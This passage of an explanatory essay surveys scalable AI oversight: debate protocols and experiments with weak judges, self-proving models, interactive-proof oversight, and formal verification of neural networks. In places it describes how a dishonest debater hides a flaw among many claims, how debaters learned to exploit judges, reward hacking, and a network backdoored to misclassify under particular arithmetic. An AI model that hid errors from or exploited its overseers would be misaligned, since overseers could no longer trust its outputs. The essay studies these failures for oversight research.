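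Each extra round doubles the length of computation that the debate can cover. A computer with n bits of memory can pass through about 2^n states, and n rounds are enough to cover that many steps. A judge with limited time can therefore use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. With a single written proof instead of a debate, the judge could settle only problems in NP, the class whose proofs are short enough to read. NP is widely believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

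The judge's share of the work can also be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for every problem debate can settle, the number of queries to the judge needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Increasing the size from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the number of queries.

### What the argument assumes

In the example, both debaters can work out the memory contents at any point of the computation. The 2018 argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, an assumption Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider too strong. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, whereas the original debate explores only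 a small part of it.

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can hide an error. Suppose A splits an easy question into 100 hard claims, one of which is false. B may know that A's answer is wrong, and therefore that some claim is false, but not which one. If B has to guess, it picks the false claim 1% of the time. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unprompted in early debate experiments.

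Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that no longer requires B to find the flaw. B gives a probability for each claim, and A has to pick one claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, A can't reliably show that B is wrong, and B wins.

This protects soundness but weakens completeness somewhat, because B can also defeat a true argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its claims. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims and each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion drops to 37%. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest A only if A can find an argument that still holds when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. An early version of the proof defined this stability condition incorrectly, and three researchers who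 became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

The judge must also be right about the last step, because the debate narrows to that one small judgment and a mistake there decides the outcome. A liar who needs only one false step has some freedom over where to put it, and can look for a place where the judge tends to go wrong. A judge with a low average error rate could therefore misjudge most debates involving such a liar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the idea that debate helps only once judges reach a minimum level of ability, and warns that a much weaker model may reason too poorly about the arguments to give a useful training signal.

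### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak judge grade a stronger model's answers. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. One strong model proposed an answer. The judge then had to decide whether it was correct, in one of three main settings:

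- **Answer only:** the judge sees the problem and the answer.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer also argues for its answer.
- **Debate:** a critic, which is the same strong model, agrees or disagrees with the answer, and both sides argue their case.

No debater had to defend a position it judged false. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing right answers and a score for recognizing wrong ones. If three-quarters of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

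Elasky and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing by how often each proposer failed when it solved the problems alone gives approximate false-accept rates:

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 35% | 49% | 22% | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 41% | 70% | 47% | +0.16 |
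| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 61% | 33% | +0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 40% | 42% | 42% | +0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 32% | 38% | 43% | 0.00 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. The third pair's gain came partly from the judge's instructions, since it fell to +0.07 with a simpler prompt.

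Consultancy is a weak baseline because seeing only one side's argument made most of the judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Debate made Opus 4.5 slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than seeing the answer alone did. It still helped Opus 4.5 overall, because that judge rejected about a third of the right answers without a critic and almost none with one. Even the best judge in the table accepted more than a fifth of wrong answers.

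### Whose judgment is it?

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three successful pairs from the others. It wasn't simply that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, which was true of every debater. In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the answer alone. The judge also checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking of its own fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. (Claude Opus made these assessments from transcripts, and no person verified a sample.)

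One of the programs that gpt-oss-20B accepted failed when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A successful judge, by contrast, started from a critic's claim about the smallest possible total for a three-node tree, worked out an example neither debater had given, and found that the program failed on it.

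Elasky and colleagues say that, with five pairs of models, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but another result fits it. When they replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as large as the debaters and reran the verdicts, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for the answer alone but stayed at about 0.84 for debate. In all three successful pairs, the judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic. A full debate did not measurably improve on showing the judge only the critic's first verdict.

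Where debate worked, the weak judge's verdicts were about as good as the strong critic's. Trusting those verdicts therefore depends largely on trusting the critic, a strong model, which using a weaker judge was supposed to avoid. The critic in this study had no incentive to mislead. If it had deliberately agreed with wrong answers, the judge would have offered little protection, since it accepted up to 65% of them when judging alone.

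Faulty labels can also make debate look worse than it is. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, where judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% without one. Many of those programs turned out to be reasonable. For example, one task asked for every date from a start date through an end date, including both, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test was written to expect nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was counted as a mistake. A later review by language models flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

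### One debater has to lie

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. One pair contrasted the claim that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the claim that it only paid for research into whether such flights were possible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend one statement, in three short turns. The judge chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it.

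In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. Each of the language models in the table below judged almost 200 debates.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
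| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. Among the people who read a debate, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. People who heard a single consultant became much more confident but no more accurate.

The study's title makes the result sound better for people than it is. The human judges started below 50%, and the debate group's 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing. The final difference from the consultancy group, which got 39 of 80 right, could also be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people, even after debate had made it worse. Carro and colleagues attribute the models' high scores to facts learned in training. A judge couldn't rely on such facts for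 questions whose answers nobody has written down yet.

To give the judges more to correct, the researchers also told half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its false belief might just have been following the first instruction.

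When the researchers combined people's verdicts into votes of three, accuracy rose from 43% before debate to 63% after. Voting didn't significantly help the models. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In groups of seven drawn from five different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This supports using varied judges, although the mixed groups also had varied personas, which could explain part of the difference.

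### Do the two studies disagree?

The May and October papers agree more than their titles suggest. In the May paper, debate helped the judge in three of five pairs. In the October paper, it significantly helped one of the models in the table, while most changed little. Carro and colleagues see their October results as consistent with the two failures in the May paper.

The judges' starting points matter more than the difference in measures. Gemini 3 Flash began with 93% of the October statements right, so it had little room to improve, whereas Qwen3.5-35B was missing most of the wrong programs in May. Elasky and colleagues compared settings using macro-F1, while Carro and colleagues compared the same judge's accuracy before and after reading a debate. This difference explains little, because a judge that is right less often after reading a debate would look worse in any sensible comparison.

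The tasks differ in what a judge can check. If a critic says a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program to check the claim. In the October debate about supersonic flight, one side says Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and the other says nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Nothing in the transcript settles this, so a judge who doesn't already know has to decide which side sounds more believable.

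The rule about lying may matter even more. In May, the critic was free to agree and was usually right, so its disagreement was informative. In October, the two debaters always disagreed because the researchers had assigned one of them the false statement. The judge could learn only from the quality of the arguments, and both sides came from the same capable model. This is closer to the situation the theory is about, and the results were worse.

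That makes the task and the critic's freedom to agree the most likely explanations, but neither study varied them separately. One could run the October statements with a critic that may agree, and the May programs with a critic that must object. It would also help to measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 knew the October facts, because the condition proposed in May depends on the critic knowing more than the judge. Carro and colleagues don't report this measurement. They also acknowledge that the gap in ability between their debater and the stronger judges was narrow.

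Neither study trained its debaters to win, so the transcripts show only how the models argued when prompted. Carro and colleagues cite three studies that did train models through debate. In one, training a model by having it debate itself made the judge more accurate. In another, training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the third, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training with a model as judge.

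### Chains of judges

If a weak model can judge a slightly stronger one, developers might build a chain in which each judge helps make a stronger model trustworthy, and that model then judges a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this would work.

For debate, they used 20 questions from each of four datasets and had language models of varying ability act as debaters and judges. Each model received one rating as a debater and another as a judge, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the debaters' rating is D and the judge's is J, the judge's chance of success is

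1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. A debater always faces an opponent arguing the other side, which may cancel out extra skill. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could still judge well when the debaters are very persuasive. On the fourth dataset, ability made little difference in either role.

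The estimate for large gaps is much less encouraging. Engels and colleagues calculate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the strongest debater were 400 points above the first judge in general ability. Elasky and colleagues note that this is the highest rate among the study's four kinds of oversight game. But a judge choosing between two debaters at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for a 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, since the models tested spanned only 274 points.

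The 51.7% figure is already based on the best number of links in the chain. Every link has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Two links that each succeed 75% of the time give 56% overall, worse than a single judgment that succeeds 60% of the time. Splitting a large gap into smaller ones helps only if it makes each judgment much easier. Engels and colleagues infer that with debate, the best number of links grows with the gap, because each new judge is better than the last while the debaters gain little. Even so, the overall chance of success falls as the gap grows.

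Multiplying the rates treats the links as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that in practice errors could carry over from one link to the next. If the first judge rewards a persuasive kind of wrong answer, the model trained on its verdicts, which becomes the next judge, may learn to accept such answers too. The calculation also assumes that each successful judgment is enough to make the stronger model trustworthy, although winning a debate shows at most that one answer was right.

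## Trained provers that answer to a fixed checker

A neural prover can work with a verifier that isn't a neural network. If a short program can check an answer with some help, developers can train only the prover, teaching it to supply that help. The verifier then stays small enough to audit, like the checker for proof-carrying code, however large the prover becomes.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. The model gives an answer and then tries to convince a hand-written verifier that the answer is right, either with a single message or by replying to a series of questions.

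### A certificate for 53

Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and adds two more numbers, 1 and −1, as a certificate. The checker then confirms that:

- 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53
- 53 divides 212 (4 times)
- 53 divides 159 (3 times)

The two divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1), which is 53.

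If the model claims 51, the checker rejects the answer with any certificate, because 212 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 51. If it claims 1, the divisions work, but no certificate satisfies the equation, because 212a + 159b is a multiple of 53 for all integers a and b. Some certificates are harder to guess than 1 and −1. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, one certificate is −11 and 13, since −506 + 507 = 1.

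The whole check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. It must also confirm that the answer is positive, a condition Amit and colleagues leave implicit. Without that condition, −53 would pass with the certificate −1 and 1. Someone reading the checker can notice the omission and fix it with one line of code.

Certificates are an old idea. A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the extended Euclidean algorithm for common divisors as an example, and gives formal proofs that small checkers of this kind are correct. Amit and colleagues replace the algorithm with a neural network, which may get the answer or the certificate wrong.

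### Every input, or the average input

A self-proving model comes with two guarantees of very different strength:

- **Soundness** is a property of the verifier and covers every question and every prover. The divisor checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer, s, is zero.
- **Verifiability** is a property of the model. It is the probability that the model convinces the verifier when someone draws the question at random from a stated distribution.

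Soundness can cover every case because it is a theorem about a short program. The argument about 53 doesn't involve the model, so it holds for any weights and any questions. Nobody has a similar theorem about what the network will write. Some prover can always convince a complete verifier, but training may not produce that prover, so developers have to estimate verifiability by testing the model on a sample of questions.

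If users start asking different kinds of questions, the model may fail more often, perhaps every time, to prove its answers. When it fails, users would have no answer they could rely on, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong one.

Verifiability also gives a lower bound on accuracy. If a model convinces the verifier on 96% of questions and s is 1%, at least 95% of its answers are right. This bound can be estimated without an answer key. When the verifier sends random queries, the bound holds only if the prover can't predict them.

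### Teaching a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues tried three ways of training:

- **Transcript learning.** The developers collect exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, and train the model to reproduce the prover's side. For common divisors, Euclid's extended algorithm can act as the honest prover.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.** The model writes an answer and a proof, and the training program updates its weights only if the verifier accepts. This needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so the researchers started from one trained on transcripts.
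- **Annotated transcripts.** The examples also include some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. The model learns to write these steps first, and a simple program removes them before the verifier sees the certificate.

The model was tiny, with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
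| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but its users couldn't tell which 0.2% of answers were wrong. After plain transcript learning, someone who relied on the checker would have discarded about 40% of the answers, nearly all of them right. Annotations almost eliminated this loss. A training run with annotations took about 75 minutes, compared with over a month on one machine for reinforcement learning.

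The annotated models did more than copy the steps of the algorithm. A model that only imitates examples of at most T steps can handle only the pairs of numbers that Euclid's algorithm finishes within T steps. At every value of T the researchers tried, the annotated models proved more answers than that.

Example proofs may be difficult to find for harder problems, but developers can start with a proof and build the question from it. Suppose a model has to factor p − 1 for a large prime p, which is generally hard. The developers can choose the factors first, multiply them and add one, then keep the result if it is prime. For example, 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 61, which is prime, so 61 becomes a training question with a known proof. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such questions may learn how the developers construct them instead of a more general method.

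Their method also requires a separate model for each task. But AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, and models that write Lean proofs also fit their definition. Some of those Lean proofs are now millions of lines long, so fixed checkers can handle far more than small arithmetic problems.

Amit and colleagues also regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train reasoning models, as an implementation of their method. The resemblance is only partial, because the reward program often compares the model's answer with an answer key, which users don't have. The model can therefore become accurate without learning to prove anything.

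A sound verifier also prevents the reward hacking that ruins some neural verifiers, because it never rewards a wrong answer. This holds only if the checking program is correct. If the divisor checker accepted −53, a policy trained against it could learn to give negative answers.

### Interactive proofs in place of debate

Common divisors have certificates that fit on one line. A long computation may have no certificate that short, but the verifier can ask the prover questions instead, as in the graph test. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, an honest prover needs only a realistic (polynomial) amount of time, and the verifier needs far less time than repeating the computation would take.

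One such protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers in the circuit. For a billion operations in 1,000 layers, the verifier's work therefore depends mainly on the number of layers. Rothblum's *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* gives a protocol for computations that take a long time but use little memory. The verifier's work grows with the memory used and only slightly with the running time. This protocol is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography it uses.

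Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose overseeing AI with protocols like these. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful, as debate requires. Their protocols need only one prover. The task must be expressed as a circuit, and the verifier must have the circuit's description. The circuit may query an oracle, an outside source such as a human expert or a database.

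Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no ordinary interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle. For example, if the oracle is human judgment and the result depends on every one of a million judgments, the verifier may have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. Their simplest protocol for this case works as follows:

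1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, after which it can't change the record without being caught.
3. It proves that some record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The verifier doesn't have to read the record for this.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
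5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgments and ε is 1%:

| | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Runs all of it, then constructs the proof | Reads the input and checks a short proof |
| Human judgments | 10,000 | 200 |

If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, 200 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.99^200, about 13%. With 700 checks, that probability falls below one in a thousand. If at most 1% are false, the result is still right, because the computation is robust. The number of checks depends on ε, not on how many judgments the computation uses, so a million judgments would also need 200 checks.

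### One bad clause in a contract

Chen and colleagues' main example is a language model that writes a legal contract too long for people to read in full. This seems a poor fit for their assumption. If the contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 of its passages are, one bad passage changes the result. If a prover lied about only that passage, 200 random checks would miss the lie 98% of the time.

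They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by taking the majority answer from several people. That doesn't help with the contract. If five people judge each passage, there are 50,000 answers, but the prover can still hide a bad passage by falsifying only three. The computation therefore tolerates at most two false answers, so ε is 2/50,000 and the protocol requires 50,000 checks, whereas judging every passage once would take 10,000.

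The protocol is better suited to results that depend on an overall proportion, such as whether the great majority of passages are readable. Chen and colleagues haven't run any experiments and leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Another of their protocols needs no robustness and queries the oracle only once, but the oracle must behave like a polynomial of limited degree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so at a random point from an enormous range, a false record almost certainly gives the wrong value. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone then has to supply its value at a random point, which will rarely be an entry in the original database. It is hard to see how a human expert could do that.

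### When the computation asks for a judgment

In these theorems, any answer the oracle gives counts as correct. If the oracle is a language model acting as judge, the random checks show that the prover recorded nearly all of the judge's verdicts accurately, but give no evidence that the verdicts were right.

A neural network is a computation, so a proof can also cover the judge's calculations. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes interactive proofs that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produced its output using a registered set of weights. With such a proof, a company couldn't secretly substitute a more lenient judge or alter the verdict. But the proof would still be valid if the registered judge accepted a flawed essay.

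Human judgment raises another problem, because the prover and the verifier may consult different people. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this problem in audits of AI models. Suppose a company grades 1,000 of its model's answers and reports that 2% are harmful. In the simplest protocol, the company discloses all 1,000 grades and an auditor regrades a few at random. If the auditor would have found 8% harmful, the two must disagree on at least 60 answers, and 49 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

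That calculation assumes that honest graders always agree. If they differ on 3% of answers, an honest company will have some mismatches, so the auditor has to tolerate a few, and a dishonest company can hide some false results among them. Couteau and colleagues prove that an audit can still work if the gap between the errors it must allow and the errors it must catch is more than twice the average disagreement. With 3% disagreement, their guarantee doesn't cover claims that are wrong by six percentage points or less. With 10% disagreement, the limit rises to 20 points, which would make the audit useless for checking a claim that 2% of answers are harmful.

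The protocol assumes the limit on disagreement without testing it. It also certifies only a number under a stated grading rule, so someone still has to decide whether the rule captures what "harmful" should mean.

### Proofs for tax returns and software

Other proposals cover only tasks with exact rules, so that checking requires no judgment. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to "proof-carrying output". A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule that a computer can apply to signed inputs and an AI's output to get a yes or no. The AI returns its output with a proof that the output satisfies the rule, and an independent program checks the proof.

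Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the output, the proof and the version of the checker. The user can't alter this record later, so an auditor can confirm what was checked and when. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, testing whether autonomous vehicles follow rules, and making recommendations transparent.

The guarantee does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule, so a tax calculation based on a forged receipt can have a valid proof.

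Max von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers* proposes something similar for programs that AI agents write, under the name scalable formal oversight. An agent that builds a calculator app, for example, would also have to prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behavior, and a theorem prover would check the proof. Programs based on formal rules could also monitor agents as they work and block unauthorized actions.

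### Tasks without a specification

The main objection to all these designs is that most work people want to oversee has no formal specification. Hammond and Adam-Day train neural verifiers for this reason. They consider programming tasks that depend partly on ordinary language and unstated knowledge of the world, and assume that specifying these formally is "impractical or impossible". They expect verifiers that learn their part of the protocol to scale better than hand-written ones.

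Using a human as an oracle, as Chen and colleagues do, only partly answers this. A person can judge whether a passage is clear, but someone still has to specify which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier needs this specification, and they leave open the problem of overseeing tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

Von Hippel concedes that formal oversight covers only what can be proved or disproved, so it wouldn't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. The reply is that it solves some safety problems, and that von Hippel knows of no better solution to those. (Von Hippel co-founded a startup that turns informal requirements into formal ones, so this is not a disinterested view.)

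Proofs are also becoming much easier to produce. *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* (2025) reported that simply asking a language model for formal proofs about code produced none that passed a checker. It proposed a system in which models would write the proofs and people would check only the specifications. Models have since written formal proofs of major theorems. The labor of proving is therefore a much weaker objection to verifying software that has a specification, but easier proving doesn't help with a task that nobody can specify.

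A specification can still be useful if it covers only part of a task, as the safety policy for packet filters did. For example, a rule that an app never sends data over the network could apply to thousands of apps. A calculator app that satisfies the rule may still get percentages wrong, and other tests would have to catch that.

For work that is partly formal, this suggests giving a fixed checker everything that has an exact rule and leaving the rest to a neural verifier. But for a legal opinion or a safety proposal, the checker might confirm that the citations exist and the sums add up, while the neural verifier would still have to judge whether the argument is good.

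## Proving properties of the verifier network itself

A neural verifier's weights are fixed numbers, so the network is a mathematical function, even if nobody can interpret it. In principle, someone could prove that it behaves well on a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. Several programs already do this for small networks. One is Marabou, which *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes as originally a rewrite of an earlier tool, Reluplex. Researchers call such programs neural network verifiers. They are called "analyzers" here because their results also need checking, which makes them provers in the sense used so far.

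### What Marabou can decide

The oldest benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five outputs: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one property the system's engineers wrote, which is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Formally, if each measurement is within a given range, the outputs must satisfy an inequality.

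Marabou searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs within the specified ranges that produce a forbidden output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on those inputs. If it reports that there is none, there is no counterexample to test, so people have to trust Marabou or have it produce a certificate.

Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, because each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. The usual exception is ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Marabou handles a ReLU by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Each case is linear, so a standard method can solve it. A network with n ReLUs may need up to 2^n cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Marabou avoids most of the splits by computing tighter limits on each neuron's value,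 but the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

### A certificate for two neurons

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified Marabou to write a certificate whenever it finds no counterexample. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

- First neuron: b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- Second neuron: b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
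- Output: y = f₂

The claim is that if x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, then y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. In slightly simplified form, the proof assumes that there is a counterexample and shows that every case is impossible:

| Case | Equation that must hold | Largest value the left side can have |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off (b₁ ≤ 0) | x₂ − x₁ + b₁ = 0 | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 |
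| First on, second off (f₂ = 0) | f₂ − y = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Both on (b₂ ≥ 0) | 2x₂ − 2x₁ − b₂ = 0 | 2 − 4 − 0 = −2 |

The left side has to equal zero but is always negative, so none of the cases can occur.

The certificate contains the tree of cases and, for most cases, a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into the one in the table. When both neurons are on, the network has five equations: x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0, f₂ − y = 0, b₁ − f₁ = 0 and b₂ − f₂ = 0. Multiplying them by −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 and adding gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution.

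The multipliers take a solver to find but only multiplication and addition to check. This is the same arrangement as proof-carrying code, with the network in place of the packet filter and Marabou in place of the untrusted producer.

### Rebuilding the checker in Imandra

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) says that proving Marabou itself correct would be close to infeasible because it is a complex, multi-platform library. Marabou also uses floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds to a fixed number of digits, and rounding errors can build up over a long calculation.

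Isac and colleagues found signs of this when they ran Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu problems. It reported no counterexample for 113 of them, and their certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of those cases. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 were impossible, so Marabou had reached the right conclusions with faulty proofs. Writing certificates added only 5.7% to its running time on average.

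One gap in the certificates is that Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof. A bug in that step could presumably produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

The first checker was a C++ program that also used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new one, Imarabou, in Imandra, a theorem prover and programming language that can calculate exactly. They proved that if Imarabou accepts the multipliers for a case, that case has no solution. They also proved that each split covers every possibility and that Marabou's rules for tightening limits are valid. They haven't yet combined these results into a proof that an accepted certificate rules out all counterexamples, so the "certified" in the paper's title applies only to the checker's core.

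Exactness made checking much slower. On 90 certificates for a robot-navigation network, the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou took 106 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every certificate. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the slowdown comes from choosing data structures that are easy to reason about rather than fast.

The missing proof is worth completing, because small checkers can have bugs too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write checkers for general logic solvers and machine-checked proofs that those checkers are sound. Philipp also found soundness defects in three existing checkers. Similar agents might now be able to finish the proof for Imarabou.

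### Hidden counterexamples

Testing an analyzer for false proofs is difficult because it requires networks with counterexamples the analyzer won't easily find. The field's annual competition mostly compares tools with one another, so if one tool reports a proof and no other finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the proof is right.

To get around this, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but classify nearby ones correctly. Strong automated attacks failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. In the two networks the researchers examined closely, an average change of less than 0.001 to a planted input was enough to make the network classify it correctly. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't assume every proof is false.

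Two leading analyzers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs on two networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The two networks had ten hidden counterexamples in total, and each tool wrongly ruled out all ten in one of its two modes. A 2023 version of Marabou wrongly ruled out 29 of the 30 counterexamples in three other networks. Marabou's 2024 version and a fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the two transformers in the set, where the older Marabou gave most of its false proofs.

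The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both tools used. It assumed that pooling windows always sit side by side, and gave wrong results without warning when they didn't. Comparing the two tools would therefore have shown agreement on a false result. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with a commercial optimization program.

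Certificates like those Isac and colleagues designed would not have prevented these Marabou errors. They cover only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, and Marabou failed on transformers and on a network that uses tanh, a smooth curve. A certificate would have helped with the pooling bug only if the checker had read the network file independently and interpreted the pooling layer correctly.

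That interpretation is part of the trusted base, like the description of Sparc instructions that Appel and colleagues had to write. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition, and that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence. The properties are also hard to review, because a claim about image recognition that takes one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines in the analyzers' standard language.

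### The network that actually runs

A correct proof about a network's mathematical function may still not apply to the network in use, because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1. A computer using standard 64-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 if it does the addition first, because it can't represent 2^53 + 1, but gets 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor in a network that recognizes handwritten digits by adding a neuron that calculates a sum of this kind. The neuron makes the network misclassify images if the result shows that the sum was computed with a particular precision or order of operations. One such network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time on a graphics chip, but only 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time on the same chip.

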